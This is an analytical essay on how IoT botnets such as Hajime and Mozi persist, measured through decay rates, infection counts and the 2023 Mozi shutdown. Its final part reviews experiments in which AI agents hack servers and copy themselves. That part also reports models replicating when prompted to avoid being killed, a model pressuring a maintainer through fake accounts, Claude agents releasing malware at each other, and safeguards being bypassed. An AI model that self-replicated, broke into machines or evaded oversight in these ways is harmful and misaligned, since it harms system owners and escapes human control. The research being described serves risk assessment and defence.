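MikroTik routers could leave the pool permanently because the company had fixed the flaw a year earlier. After the scans began, it told customers to upgrade and block the affected ports. Many of the routers belonged to internet providers, whose staff could repair them in batches. In the MikroTik forum thread *RouterOS making unaccounted outbound winbox connections*, a user named Nathan described infected customer routers that were making hundreds of connections a second, and estimated that a few hundred might need repair. Another operator found that a partner had forgotten to apply firewall rules to a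 batch of devices, updated them and thought the attack was over. A third switched off the web service on every router in the network. These are anecdotes, but similar work by many providers would explain a decline over several weeks.

Competition from rival botnets better explains why Hajime's gain from the GPON exploit was brief. In *GPON Exploit in the Wild (III)*, Wang, Liu and colleagues found at least five botnet families using the flaws within ten days of their publication. Hajime closed several login and management ports on the devices it infected, but it is not known to have closed the web port that the GPON attack used. A rival could therefore have infected a router that Hajime already held, and one rival, Mettle, closed the web ports after infecting a router. But Wang and colleagues estimated that each botnet's exploit worked on only about 2% of GPON routers, possibly a different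 2% for each, and nobody counted how many routers one botnet took from another.

Double counting may have exaggerated the peaks. Devices received new keys whenever the core program changed, so a device that updated during a 20-minute interval could be counted twice. This could have affected the count on 26 March, when the operator released a new core program. Double counting cannot explain the first jump, because on 25 March many new keys appeared without a matching number of old ones disappearing.

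Counting addresses would have exaggerated the outbreak far more. In less than three days, 360 Netlab recorded 861,131 addresses scanning for MikroTik routers, about nine times the highest number of devices in any 20-minute interval. About 585,000 of the addresses were in Brazil, where Hajime had already infected many devices. Every device that had received the new attack program scanned for MikroTik routers, even if it wasn't a MikroTik router itself.

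The updates might also have enlarged the botnet without any new exploit. 360 Netlab's *Is Hajime botnet dead?* reports that infections fell in the second half of July 2017, when the operator released nothing, and rose quickly on 6 and 12 August after updates resumed. The August updates only patched existing code, and may have repaired something that had stopped working. But a pause in updates does not in itself make Hajime shrink. The operator released nothing between 30 October 2017 and 17 March 2018, yet the infection count was steady from January, when measurements began, until the new exploit.

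The exploits therefore had not produced a lasting increase in the total by the end of May. They may still have prevented a decline. Infections in Brazil fell from March to April, and without the newly infected routers elsewhere, the botnet might have ended the spring well below 40,000.

### Hajime in 2022 and 2023

Hajime's operator released no updates after 2018. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* put the botnet's average daily size from July 2022 to February 2023 at about 14,300, which was a third of its level in May 2018, and Mozi's at about 17,100. 360 Netlab's *P2P Botnets* ranked Hajime above Mozi in autumn 2022, but it counted addresses, which may explain the different order. It also found little change in Hajime's size over three months.

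The fall from 42,042 to 14,300 is an average net decay of about 0.5% a week, compared with a median of 0.9% for Conficker. The rate is approximate because the two counts came from different methods, but the later study found a similar rate over its eight months, when Hajime lost an average of 11.5 devices a day. The median infection lasted 5.55 hours, but the mean was 96.7 hours because a stable core of devices stayed infected for days at a time. On an average day, about 8,500 of the keys had already been active for more than 24 hours.

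The devices infected in 2022 suggest that the MikroTik exploit had a lasting effect. The researchers looked up two days of Hajime's addresses in Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and got information on 11,444 of them. Of these, 4,631 (40%) matched MikroTik products, compared with less than 1% of the identifiable devices before the exploit. Iran, Russia and India, where infections had risen sharply after the exploit, were among the four most infected countries. Brazil, which had produced nearly half of all keys in 2018, had only 4% of infections.

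The GPON exploit left less trace. Mexico, where it had brought in the most devices, was no longer among the ten most infected countries.

If MikroTik routers really made up 40% of the botnet in 2022, then without them Hajime, decaying at 0.5% a week, would have shrunk to its 2022 size about two years earlier. Two years is probably an overestimate, because MikroTik routers are easier to identify than most of the other devices, and Hajime could also have infected some of the routers by guessing passwords. Still, an exploit whose effect on the botnet's total size seemed to vanish within ten weeks may have delayed its decline by a year or more.

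## Mozi: a botnet that kept spreading without updates

Mozi first appeared in September 2019 and mainly infects home routers and digital video recorders. Black Lotus Labs' *New Mozi malware family quietly amasses IoT bots* reports that its authors built it from the source code of Mirai and two similar families, Gafgyt and IoT Reaper. They were under arrest by the summer of 2021, and someone shut down much of the botnet in 2023, but in 2025 it was still infecting devices, mostly through flaws at least seven years old.

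### A worm that hosts its own code

A router infected with Mozi spreads it by guessing Telnet passwords, as Mirai does, and by using about a dozen exploits. Mohammed and colleagues count 15 exploits. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* also lists 15, but three of its entries are password guessing over different login services, which leaves 12. Two of those three belong to separate programs. 360 Netlab's *The Mostly Dead Mozi and Its’ Lingering Bots* describes one that guesses FTP passwords to infect Windows computers and another that guesses SSH passwords to infect Linux machines. Both mined cryptocurrency for Mozi's authors and joined the same peer-to-peer network.

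Devices infected with Mozi can infect others on their own, whereas Mirai's needed their operators' loader. When an infected device finds another with an open port, it sends an exploit containing a command to download the worm from a small web server on the infected device. The new device then finds other members of the botnet through BitTorrent's public directory and starts scanning.

A camera behind a home router cannot normally serve files to outsiders. From January 2020, Mozi got around this by sending the router a request to open a port. It also looked up its public address, because a download link containing a private one would have failed.

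Unlike Hajime, Mozi survives a restart on many devices because it copies itself into the folders from which they start programs automatically. Microsoft's *How to proactively defend against Mozi IoT botnet* (2021) describes extra steps Mozi takes to stay on Netgear, Huawei and ZTE equipment.

### Two years without an author

The arrests took place in June or July 2021, depending on the account. In August, 360 Netlab, which had helped the Chinese police, reported that nobody had updated Mozi for quite some time and that its main version dated from January 2020. The team expected the botnet to shrink unevenly but thought it might survive for a long time. A Radware researcher quoted in The Record's *Mozi botnet authors arrested in China* said it would probably linger for months, as another botnet had after its takedown in 2020.

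*The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* measured Mozi from July 2022 to February 2023, a year after the arrests, and found that it shrank by an average of only 1.3 devices a day. In a botnet of about 17,000 devices, that is roughly 0.05% a week, a tenth of Hajime's rate in the same months. The true decline may have been faster, because the researchers added another crawler on 19 July 2022, which raised the later counts.

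The total stayed steady, but the number of infections in some networks changed greatly. One Russian network typically had about 2,900 infected devices until 7 December 2022, when nearly all of them disappeared. The researchers suspected that the provider had isolated or patched them. Infections rose in other networks, although Mozi had no new exploits. In one Indian network, a rise coincided with the first infections in a block of addresses, so the provider may have made the devices there reachable from the internet.

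The researchers also suspected that Mozi was spreading among the devices of customers who shared a public IP address. Outsiders cannot normally reach these devices, but an infected one may be able to attack the others from inside the provider's network.

### The 2023 shutdown

Mozi's activity collapsed in India on 8 August 2023 and in China on 16 August. The Hacker News' *Kill Switch* (2023) reports that the number of infected hosts fell from about 13,300 on 7 August to 3,500 three days later. The security company ESET (2023) recorded an 89% drop in addresses attacking its honeypots.

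On 27 September ESET found what it considers the cause, a configuration file with a command for infected devices to download an update. The update stopped Mozi, replaced its file, switched off remote login services and blocked several ports. It kept Mozi's method of launching itself when a device restarts. Ivan Bešina of ESET told Dark Reading's *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet* that the update protected devices against reinfection even after a restart.

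Blocking the ports was probably more important than removing the worm. If the update had only cleaned the devices, the remaining infected ones could have reinfected them, and in the simple epidemic model the infection would have returned to its old level. A device with blocked ports is no longer vulnerable for as long as the block lasts.

The update had a valid signature and closely resembled Mozi's original code, so ESET suggested that it came from either Mozi's authors or Chinese police who had made them cooperate. Someone with a stolen key could also have sent it, though ESET did not mention this. The collapses in India and China came a week apart, which suggests that the sender targeted the countries one at a time.

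The link between the update and the August collapse is an inference. ESET first recorded the server that hosted the file on 20 September, six weeks after infections began to fall in India. Still, it is hard to think of another event that would have deactivated so many bots in two countries within days.

Defenders against Conficker could not send a removal program because they lacked its authors' private key. Mozi had a similar safeguard, but whoever sent the 2023 update had the key and could use the botnet's own update channel against it. Whoever controls the key can therefore use an update channel to end an outbreak or prolong it.

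### Mozi in 2025

Mohammed and colleagues collected data for ten months from March 2025. They made more than 2,000 unused addresses accept incoming connections. Mozi sends its exploit as soon as a connection opens, without checking what is at the other end, so the researchers could record the attack and download the worm from the attacking device. For about four months they also ran a crawler that requested each infected device's list of up to 128 other members of the botnet.

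From late March to mid-July, the researchers found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day. Many of these hosts appeared only in the crawler's results, so the researchers checked whether they were real infections by looking for them in the records of a larger network telescope. Of 172,706 addresses that had never attacked the answering addresses, all but 6,065 had sent packets to the telescope. This suggests that most were scanning, but because the telescope never answers, its records don't show which malware sent a packet, or which of several devices behind a shared address it came from.

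Half of the device identifiers lasted less than 10.4 hours, and the average was 48.8 hours. As with Hajime's keys, a device gets a new identifier whenever Mozi restarts, so a single long infection can appear as a series of short ones.

The researchers downloaded 413 copies of Mozi and could unpack 347. They sorted these by the text inside them and found five versions, all still spreading. No new version appeared during the study. The five configuration files in circulation did not change either, and the two most common still contained an instruction to report to a statistics page that had apparently gone offline. According to TechRadar's *New Androxgh0st botnet targets vulnerabilities in IoT devices and web applications*, researchers at the security company CloudSEK had claimed that another botnet, Androxgh0st, had taken over Mozi's capabilities. If so, this left no trace in the versions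 that Mozi's own devices were spreading.

Ten of the 11 exploits that the researchers identified were old too, but the most frequent one has a catalogue number from 2022, a year after the arrests. The researchers treat this exploit as evidence that Mozi had not changed for a while, but do not explain how it could have got into a program whose developers had stopped working on it. Attackers may have used the flaw before anyone catalogued it, or the researchers may have matched an older exploit to the wrong entry. Someone could also have modified Mozi after the arrests, although ESET saw no new code spreading before the shutdown.

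A few long-lived devices connected much of the peer-to-peer network. The researchers identified 710 devices that appeared more than 5,000 times in other members' lists, and nearly 97% of all members had listed at least one of them. Eighty-three of the 710 stayed active throughout the measurements. Each member keeps a device on its list as long as the device answers, so devices that rarely go offline end up on many lists.

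Mohammed and colleagues suggest that removing these devices could disrupt the botnet. Removing them might well prevent commands from reaching every infected device, but it would probably do little to stop new infections, because an infected device finds its own targets and sends them the worm directly, without using the lists.

### The rise in Pakistan

From about 3 September 2025, the number of attacking addresses in Pakistan rose sharply. At one provider, Cyber Internet Services, it went from 4 to 1,014. The count for the network with the most infections hardly changed, going from 2,050 to 1,951. Mohammed and colleagues think that old devices, possibly no longer supported by their manufacturers, had been newly connected to the internet. They point out that an exploit for an old Netgear router dominated the attacks from the networks that grew.

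That is weak evidence of how the devices became infected, because the exploit a device sends shows what it is trying to attack, not how Mozi entered it. The researchers also say they ruled out address changes and address sharing as the cause of the rise, but their data on the number of identifiers per address end in July, before the rise began.

The rise was concentrated at a few providers, which also fits a change in network settings. If Cyber Internet Services moved customers from shared addresses to individual ones, devices in use for years could have become reachable, raising the number of visible addresses even without new infections. Old equipment does stay online for a long time. Censys counted more than 500,000 hosts still reporting a web server program discontinued in 2005. This makes the researchers' explanation plausible, but equipment already connected could have caused the rise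 just as easily.

### Comparing the counts

Published figures for Mozi's size range from a few thousand to 1.5 million, mainly because they measure different things:

| Period | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2020 | 2,191 | Devices offering the worm's files | Black Lotus Labs |
| September 2020 | 160,000 | Infected systems a day, at the peak | 360 Netlab, in The Record |
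| 2019 to 2021 | 1.5 million | All devices infected up to the arrests | 360 Netlab, in The Record |
| January to April 2022 | Almost 500,000 | New bots over four months | ESET |
| September to December 2022 | 289,000 | New bots over four months | ESET |
| July 2022 to February 2023 | 17,125 | Daily average, cautious estimate | *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* |
| July 2022 to February 2023 | 20,672 | Daily average, distinct addresses | *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* |
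| 10 August 2023 | 3,500 | Hosts still active after the collapse in India | The Hacker News |
| March to July 2025 | 12,501 | Daily average, hosts from all sensors | Mohammed and colleagues |

In the eight months when Mozi averaged about 17,000 devices a day, the same crawlers recorded 919,518 addresses, a gap much like Hajime's. Devices changing addresses probably inflated ESET's figures for 2022 in the same way. Those figures fell by a quarter between the middle and last thirds of the year, while the crawlers found hardly any decline. If ESET left out addresses it had already recorded, its count would tend to fall even if the botnet was stable.

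Changing addresses inflate a daily count only slightly, so they cannot explain the figure of 160,000 for September 2020. If 360 Netlab counted in a comparable way, Mozi shrank by almost 90% before the crawlers began, a net decline of a little over 2% a week and more than twice Conficker's median rate. In that case, the stable population of 2022 was what remained of a much larger outbreak.

IBM's *A new botnet attack just mozied into town* attributed to Mozi nearly 90% of the traffic it observed from household and similar devices between October 2019 and June 2020. This does not show that Mozi had infected 90% of such devices. In 2025, Mozi accounted for 80.8% of the addresses that sent exploits to the answering sensors in the study by Mohammed and colleagues, but only 2.96% of the packets.

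Mohammed and colleagues consider their average of 12,501 consistent with earlier ones, about 17,000 in 2022 and 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019. The 2019 range is doubtful because Black Lotus Labs had found only 1,205 devices offering the worm's files by 27 December that year. The lab may have missed many infections, or the range may be from a later period.

The comparison with 2022 is better but still rough. The figure of 17,000 is the sum of the largest number of devices active at the same time in each network, a method meant to avoid double counting. The 2022 figure closer to a count of hosts by address is 20,672, and the 2025 figure would be about 40% lower than that. But the earlier study used up to three crawlers and the later one used a single crawler at one address, so some of the difference may come from weaker coverage. The two studies show that Mozi was still within a factor of two of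 its earlier size, but they do not give a reliable rate of decline.

The 2023 shutdown also falls between them. If it removed three quarters to nine tenths of about 20,000 infected hosts, some 2,000 to 5,000 remained, and Mozi must have grown back considerably by 2025. The growth cannot have been immediate, since ESET's report covers the months to November 2023 and describes no recovery. This fits an update that protected the devices it reached, so that Mozi could recover only as other vulnerable devices appeared or the protection failed.

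Alternatively, the shutdown may have been less complete than it seemed. ESET's honeypots recorded only devices that attacked them, and in 2025 the answering addresses detected far fewer infections than the crawler did. The 2023 counts may therefore have missed many infected devices both before and after the collapse. Without crawler data from late 2023 and 2024, nobody can tell how much of the 2025 population survived the shutdown and how much was new.

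### Several exploits or self-hosted code

Mozi is good evidence that a worm can persist for years with a fixed set of routes if vulnerable devices keep appearing. If owners permanently replaced or repaired 1% of infected devices a week, a botnet of 12,500 would need only 125 newly vulnerable devices a week, worldwide, to stay the same size. The thousand or so additional addresses at Cyber Internet Services would have covered about eight weeks of such losses if they were all new infections.

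Mozi's survival also depended on a small number of internet providers. In 2022 and 2023, ten networks contained about four fifths of its infections. If those providers had acted as the Russian provider apparently did, the botnet would probably have been far smaller, regardless of which exploits it used.

It is much harder to say how much the number of exploits contributed, because Mozi also hosted its code on infected devices and could survive restarts. Nobody has measured a version with a single exploit, or one with the same exploits and a central download server.

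Hosting its code on infected devices helped Mozi keep spreading after its developers stopped updating it. Mirai botnets often lost their servers within days, and with them the ability to infect new devices. Mohammed and colleagues compared Mozi with another botnet that was active in 2025. That botnet had only seven download servers, while 165,989 addresses were serving Mozi. Its servers lasted longer on average, about 30 days compared with 9 for Mozi's, but blocking seven addresses would have cut off its supply of code. The other botnet used two exploits against web server software, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of self-hosting.

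Mozi rarely competed with Hajime for devices, which is the best evidence that Mozi's exploits mattered. Both worms guess passwords and share three router exploits, but on any day fewer than 1% of their addresses overlapped. In eight months the researchers found only 611 addresses where one botnet might have taken a device from the other. Hajime loses most devices when they restart, so Mozi should have captured many more if both worms could infect the same ones. The exploits they didn't share probably gave them different pools of devices.

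Mozi might have survived with only its one or two most productive exploits instead of a dozen, though probably as a smaller botnet. ESET found that most of the infected devices were of four types, including the Netgear routers and one family of fibre-optic home routers, so several of the other exploits may have added few devices. Slammer, which also carried all its code with it, lasted for years by exploiting a single flaw.

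## AI agents that choose their own routes of infection

Mozi lasted for years without new routes of infection because devices vulnerable to the old ones kept appearing. A worm that could find new routes by itself would depend less on such devices. Since 2025 several teams have tested whether AI agents can spread from machine to machine. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, connected to software that lets it run commands and read the results.

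### How an agent differs from a scripted worm

A scripted worm tries a fixed set of routes, and only its authors can add new ones. Once defenders had blocked Conficker's domains, most machines with variant B got no new routes, and they had fewer targets as people patched or replaced their computers.

An AI agent can examine a machine, pick a suitable route of infection and try another if that one fails. It may also work out a route that its makers never considered. If the model runs on the infected machines, the agent can keep doing this after it is cut off from its makers. Human operators can also change routes, as RondoDox's operators did when they rotated exploits, but only while they keep working and their servers stay online.

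A simple calculation shows how this could lengthen an outbreak. Suppose that patches and replacements close a share δ of a worm's working routes each month, and that the worm gains ν new ones. The number of working routes then settles at

ν/δ

A scripted worm with no authors to update it gains no new routes, so ν is zero. If it starts with ten routes and loses 10% of them a month, it has about three left after a year and fewer than one after two years. With the same loss rate, an agent that finds a new route every two months (ν = 0.5) would settle at 0.5/0.1 = 5 routes.

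The calculation wrongly treats all routes as equal. The experiments so far mostly test whether an agent can enter machines in which researchers have planted a flaw, and they don't measure ν.

An agent's built-in knowledge ends with its training, so one cut off from its makers would also have to read about later flaws or discover them itself before it could use them. But without an update channel, it could not receive a shutdown command like the one that disabled much of Mozi, unless its makers had built one in.

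### Experiments with agents that spread

*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models on the separate steps of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model to a new machine. The models succeeded at many steps, but the researchers did not consider them a credible threat. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes a study by Xudong Pan of Fudan University and colleagues in which 11 of 32 models copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". In other experiments, Pan found that models would break into remote systems and copy themselves there.

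In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told an agent to break into a server through a flawed web application, copy a complete language model to it and start the copy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, also succeeded in 33%.

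These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. Including refusals lowers GPT-5.4's rate to 15% and Opus 4.6's to about 72%. Neither model copied itself, because their developers keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Only the Qwen agents replicated themselves in the full sense.

In one successful demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, using a different flaw each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt. In repeated tests with a larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

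A worm could still spread at rates that low. At a success rate of 6%, a copy that tried 17 vulnerable machines would infect just over one on average, which is enough for the worm to grow. The researchers did not test whether an agent could find that many, because they gave it the address of each target.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an agent on a larger network of 33 virtual machines that imitated servers, office computers and household devices. The agent started without knowing the network's layout. It used a downloadable model from 2025 that runs on a single GPU, the type of processor on which most AI models run. In 15 runs of seven days each, it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines on average and left working copies of itself on 20.4. The longest chains of infection reached seven generations. The paper reports that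 the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure appears to be the share of correctly identified flaws that the agent then exploited.

Individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded 44% of the time. In two thirds of the failures, the agent had identified the flaw and chosen a suitable technique but wrote faulty code. Other copies then tried the same machine, so the worm as a whole did better than any single agent.

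No one helped the agent after its launch, but the researchers' software divided each attack into phases, supplied guidance for the situation at hand and included ready-made tools for installing a copy. The agent copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over when it had these tools, but consistently made mistakes at this stage without them. A large part of this "adaptive" worm was therefore still scripted, although the agent sometimes rewrote its own code to get around obstacles without being told to.

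Anthropic's experiment concerned cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026) report in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that models with up to 30 billion parameters can already perform many of the steps of self-replication but make mistakes when they combine them. GLM-5.2, a larger downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole process in simplified tests. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, it reached all eight machines on a test network in four of five trials. *Claude团队又搞事* (华尔街见闻, 2026), a Chinese news article, adds that it reached seven in the fifth.

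The same article says that GLM-5.2 was installing a model with 8 billion parameters, so the test does not show that the installed model could have kept spreading without the larger one. In another test, small models left notes for later copies. These notes worked like updates that no person had to write. The success rate for setting up a model on a new machine rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

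| Experiment | Model | Machines | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues, single copy | Claude Opus 4.6, installing a Qwen model | One target per run | 81% of runs, refusals excluded | Instructions and the target's address |
| Air and colleagues, single copy | Qwen3.6-27B | One target per run | 33% of runs, refusals excluded | Instructions and the target's address |
| Air and colleagues, chain | Qwen3.6-27B | Four, including the first | Three copies in 2 hours 41 minutes | One prompt at the start; targets arranged in advance |
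| Guan and colleagues | Downloadable model from 2025 | 33 | Copies on 20.4 machines on average after seven days | Guidance and copying tools; none after launch |
| Zhou and Freeman | GLM-5.2, installing a smaller model | Eight | All eight in four of five trials | Instructions to spread; targets without a login |

### Known flaws and new ones

None of these three experiments tested whether an agent could discover an unknown flaw in widely used software and spread through it. Guan and colleagues came closest to testing new routes. They included three machines with flaws published in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended, and the agent took control in 41 of 67 attempts, using published information that the researchers' software retrieved for it. For two of the flaws, one document with public instructions was enough. The agent could therefore exploit newly published flaws,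 but other people had already found them and explained how to use them.

Many of the other machines were vulnerable because of setup mistakes, such as a default password or a badly protected web form, rather than a catalogued flaw. The agent had to find each mistake and work out an attack without a published example. It succeeded about as often as it did with catalogued flaws (55% against 52%, with each machine weighted equally).

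This result may be the more important one for how long an outbreak lasts, because a software company can't release a patch for a customer's mistake. Conficker's password guessing outlasted its original exploit for a similar reason, but it worked only on the passwords in its list, whereas an agent could look for a different mistake on each machine.

More capable models can now both find software flaws and build exploits for them, and a worm needs both. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. It also reports that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, can build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

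The routes can include pressure on people as well as technical methods. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described how Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

### Test networks and defended ones

All three test environments were easier to attack than a real network. Every machine in Guan and colleagues' test had at least one exploitable flaw, and none ran antivirus or other active defences. The web applications in Palisade's tests each had one simple flaw and exposed a login for the server, which real applications rarely do. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic had removed some security steps from its tests. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating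 system, wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' software launched the agents, that the agents were instructed to spread, and that the target machines required no login.

Kurtzer's objection is fair on the difficulty of breaking in. It does less to weaken the separate result about installing a model on unfamiliar hardware, in which a 9-billion-parameter model got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The instruction to spread also matters little if the concern is a criminal deliberately releasing such a worm.

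How often an agent's attempts succeed depends heavily on the share of machines that are vulnerable. Code Red could infect about 360,000 of 10 million machines running Microsoft's web server, or 3.6%. If an agent tried machines at random on a network like that and succeeded in 44% of its attempts on the vulnerable ones, only about one attempt in 63 would work. A failed attempt takes a scripted worm almost no work, but an agent may take many steps to examine a machine it cannot enter. A quick scan could rule out some of these machines first, though it would also give defenders something to detect.

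Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look far less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring (Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*). Air and colleagues reply that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while a 2024 report found that companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. But that median covers all kinds of intruders, including many who try to stay hidden. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their agent no means of hiding, so neither experiment shows how long a spreading agent would go unnoticed.

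*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the work of Guan and colleagues as stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation. It also notes that the familiar measures of patching, dividing a network into separate parts, isolating infected machines and cancelling stolen passwords still block the agent's paths. Some of these do not depend on knowing which route the agent will choose, because the agent can't use any exploit, old or new, on a machine it can't reach.

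### Computing power and speed

Slammer was 404 bytes long, while the larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests took up about 119 gigabytes, almost 300 million times as much. Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. Air and colleagues answer that companies that work with AI routinely move files of this size, and that an agent can download a public model instead of copying it from the last victim. But few servers on the internet have a suitable GPU, and the researchers consider finding vulnerable ones the main obstacle to an outbreak.

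Guan and colleagues got around the shortage of GPUs by letting infected machines without one send their queries to the model through infected machines that had one. Only five of the 33 machines on their network counted as GPU machines, so most copies depended on a few others. If some GPU machines were lost, the rest could take over, but if defenders removed all of them, the remaining copies could not plan new attacks, much as Mirai's devices could not infect others after losing their loader. In the main experiment, a shared pool of GPUs outside the infected machines did the computing. In a separate test, installing the model on a machine with its own GPU succeeded in about 69% of 32 attempts.

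Household devices are far more numerous but very slow. Anthropic's researchers divided a 26-billion-parameter model among 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. According to the Chinese article, the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. An agent would have to fit all its planning and code into about 34,000 tokens a day, roughly the length of a short book. The researchers set up the boxes themselves, so the test did not show whether an agent could take them over.

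The article also estimates that a botnet of two million such devices, about the size of Kimwolf at its peak, would produce 80,000 tokens a second. That is as much as 40 H100s, a GPU common in data centres. The estimate seems generous, because two million devices make about 133,000 groups of 15, which at 0.39 tokens a second each would produce only 52,000.

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of devices infected by such a worm to take days to double. Early in its outbreak, Mirai doubled every 75 minutes. A worm that doubled every three days would grow almost 60 times more slowly, and defenders could stop its growth by removing an extra 23% of the infected devices a day (ln 2 divided by 3). To stop Mirai's early growth, they would have had to clean every infected device about 13 times a day.

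Restarts and failures would slow it further. Half of Mozi's device identifiers lasted less than about ten hours. If each of 15 boxes had a 5% chance of dropping out on a given day, all 15 would stay up that day only 46% of the time. Software that replaced missing boxes would reduce this problem, and a copy stored on disk could start again after a restart, but both would take time that a small scripted worm does not need.

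An agent could avoid carrying a model by writing an ordinary worm. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that three Claude agents with incompatible tasks used self-replicating malware against each other in an Anthropic experiment. An ordinary worm would be small and fast, but its routes would be as fixed as Nimda's unless the agent kept a channel for updating it, which defenders could attack as they did Conficker's.

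People may also use AI to find exploits for conventional worms. In a pilot survey for GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, security experts and forecasters estimated the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI had made the ability to develop top-level exploits widely available. The survey took place in 2025, before Mythos, so most respondents were making forecasts about a capability they had not observed.

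### The supply of new flaws

An agent that relies on published flaws has more to choose from every month. The security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers are known to have exploited about 1.4% of the flaws.

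VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives the same share for the first half of 2026, down from 1.9% a year earlier. But a smaller share of a much larger total can mean more exploited flaws. At 1.4%, 100,000 published flaws would correspond to 1,400 exploited ones, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck (2026) added to its list in 2025. The share is easy to misread because VulnCheck divides the number of flaws first known to be exploited in a period by the number published in that period, and many of the exploited flaws were published earlier.

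Attackers are exploiting new flaws faster by one measure but slower by another. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of the year. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, but the share exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.93% to 23.43%. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) found that the number of newly published serious flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146 in 2025.

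Of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's count, 148 had been public for more than a year before anyone was known to exploit them, and 55 of these for more than four years. A worm that can read advisories can therefore use flaws neglected for years as well as the newest ones.

It is unknown how many of these flaws would be useful to a worm. Many affect obscure products, require a password or do not let an attacker run code. Human attackers may ignore most of the other 98.6% because they are worthless, or because developing an exploit takes time they would rather spend on a surer target. An AI agent makes a big difference only if the obstacle is time.

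The evidence so far does not clearly favour either explanation. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck identified as found with AI tools, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Much of the AI-written exploit code that people published for flaws from 2025 was broken or fake. Guan and colleagues also found that faulty code was their agent's main weakness, but models have improved quickly at this kind of task. In Palisade's tests, the scores of Anthropic's Opus models rose from 6% to 81% between versions released nine months apart.

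### Repair and the defenders' use of AI

The models that help attackers find flaws also help defenders find them first, but a flaw remains a route of infection until someone writes a fix and owners install it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had a recorded fix. Earlier that year, VulnCheck found that Anthropic's more than 23,000 findings had led to 126 catalogue entries, and that attackers were known to have exploited only one of those flaws.

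A slow fix is not necessarily dangerous while a flaw remains secret. Publishing the fix can reveal the flaw to attackers, and the time owners take to install it then becomes critical, but these counts do not measure that time. Most owners of the servers that Code Red had infected took more than a month to install the fix. Automatic updates have since made repair much faster on ordinary computers, but they do not help routers that manufacturers no longer support.

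Defenders can also use agents inside their own networks. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and patch weaknesses instead of exploiting them. An owner's agent has legitimate access and can inspect a machine's settings directly, whereas an intruder has to infer them from outside. The owner's agent also needs no stolen computing power. These advantages exist only where somebody is responsible for the machine, and often nobody is responsible for household devices.

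Adaptation would probably lengthen an outbreak most in poorly monitored company networks, where machines are powerful enough to run a model and patches keep closing the routes that a scripted worm relies on. On household devices, the old routes stay open for years, so a scripted worm such as Mozi can persist without finding new ones. An agent would also have to run on these devices' far slower hardware. Adaptation could still help an agent spread among them if providers blocked Mozi's routes, or if the agent found a way into devices that existing botnets cannot infect.
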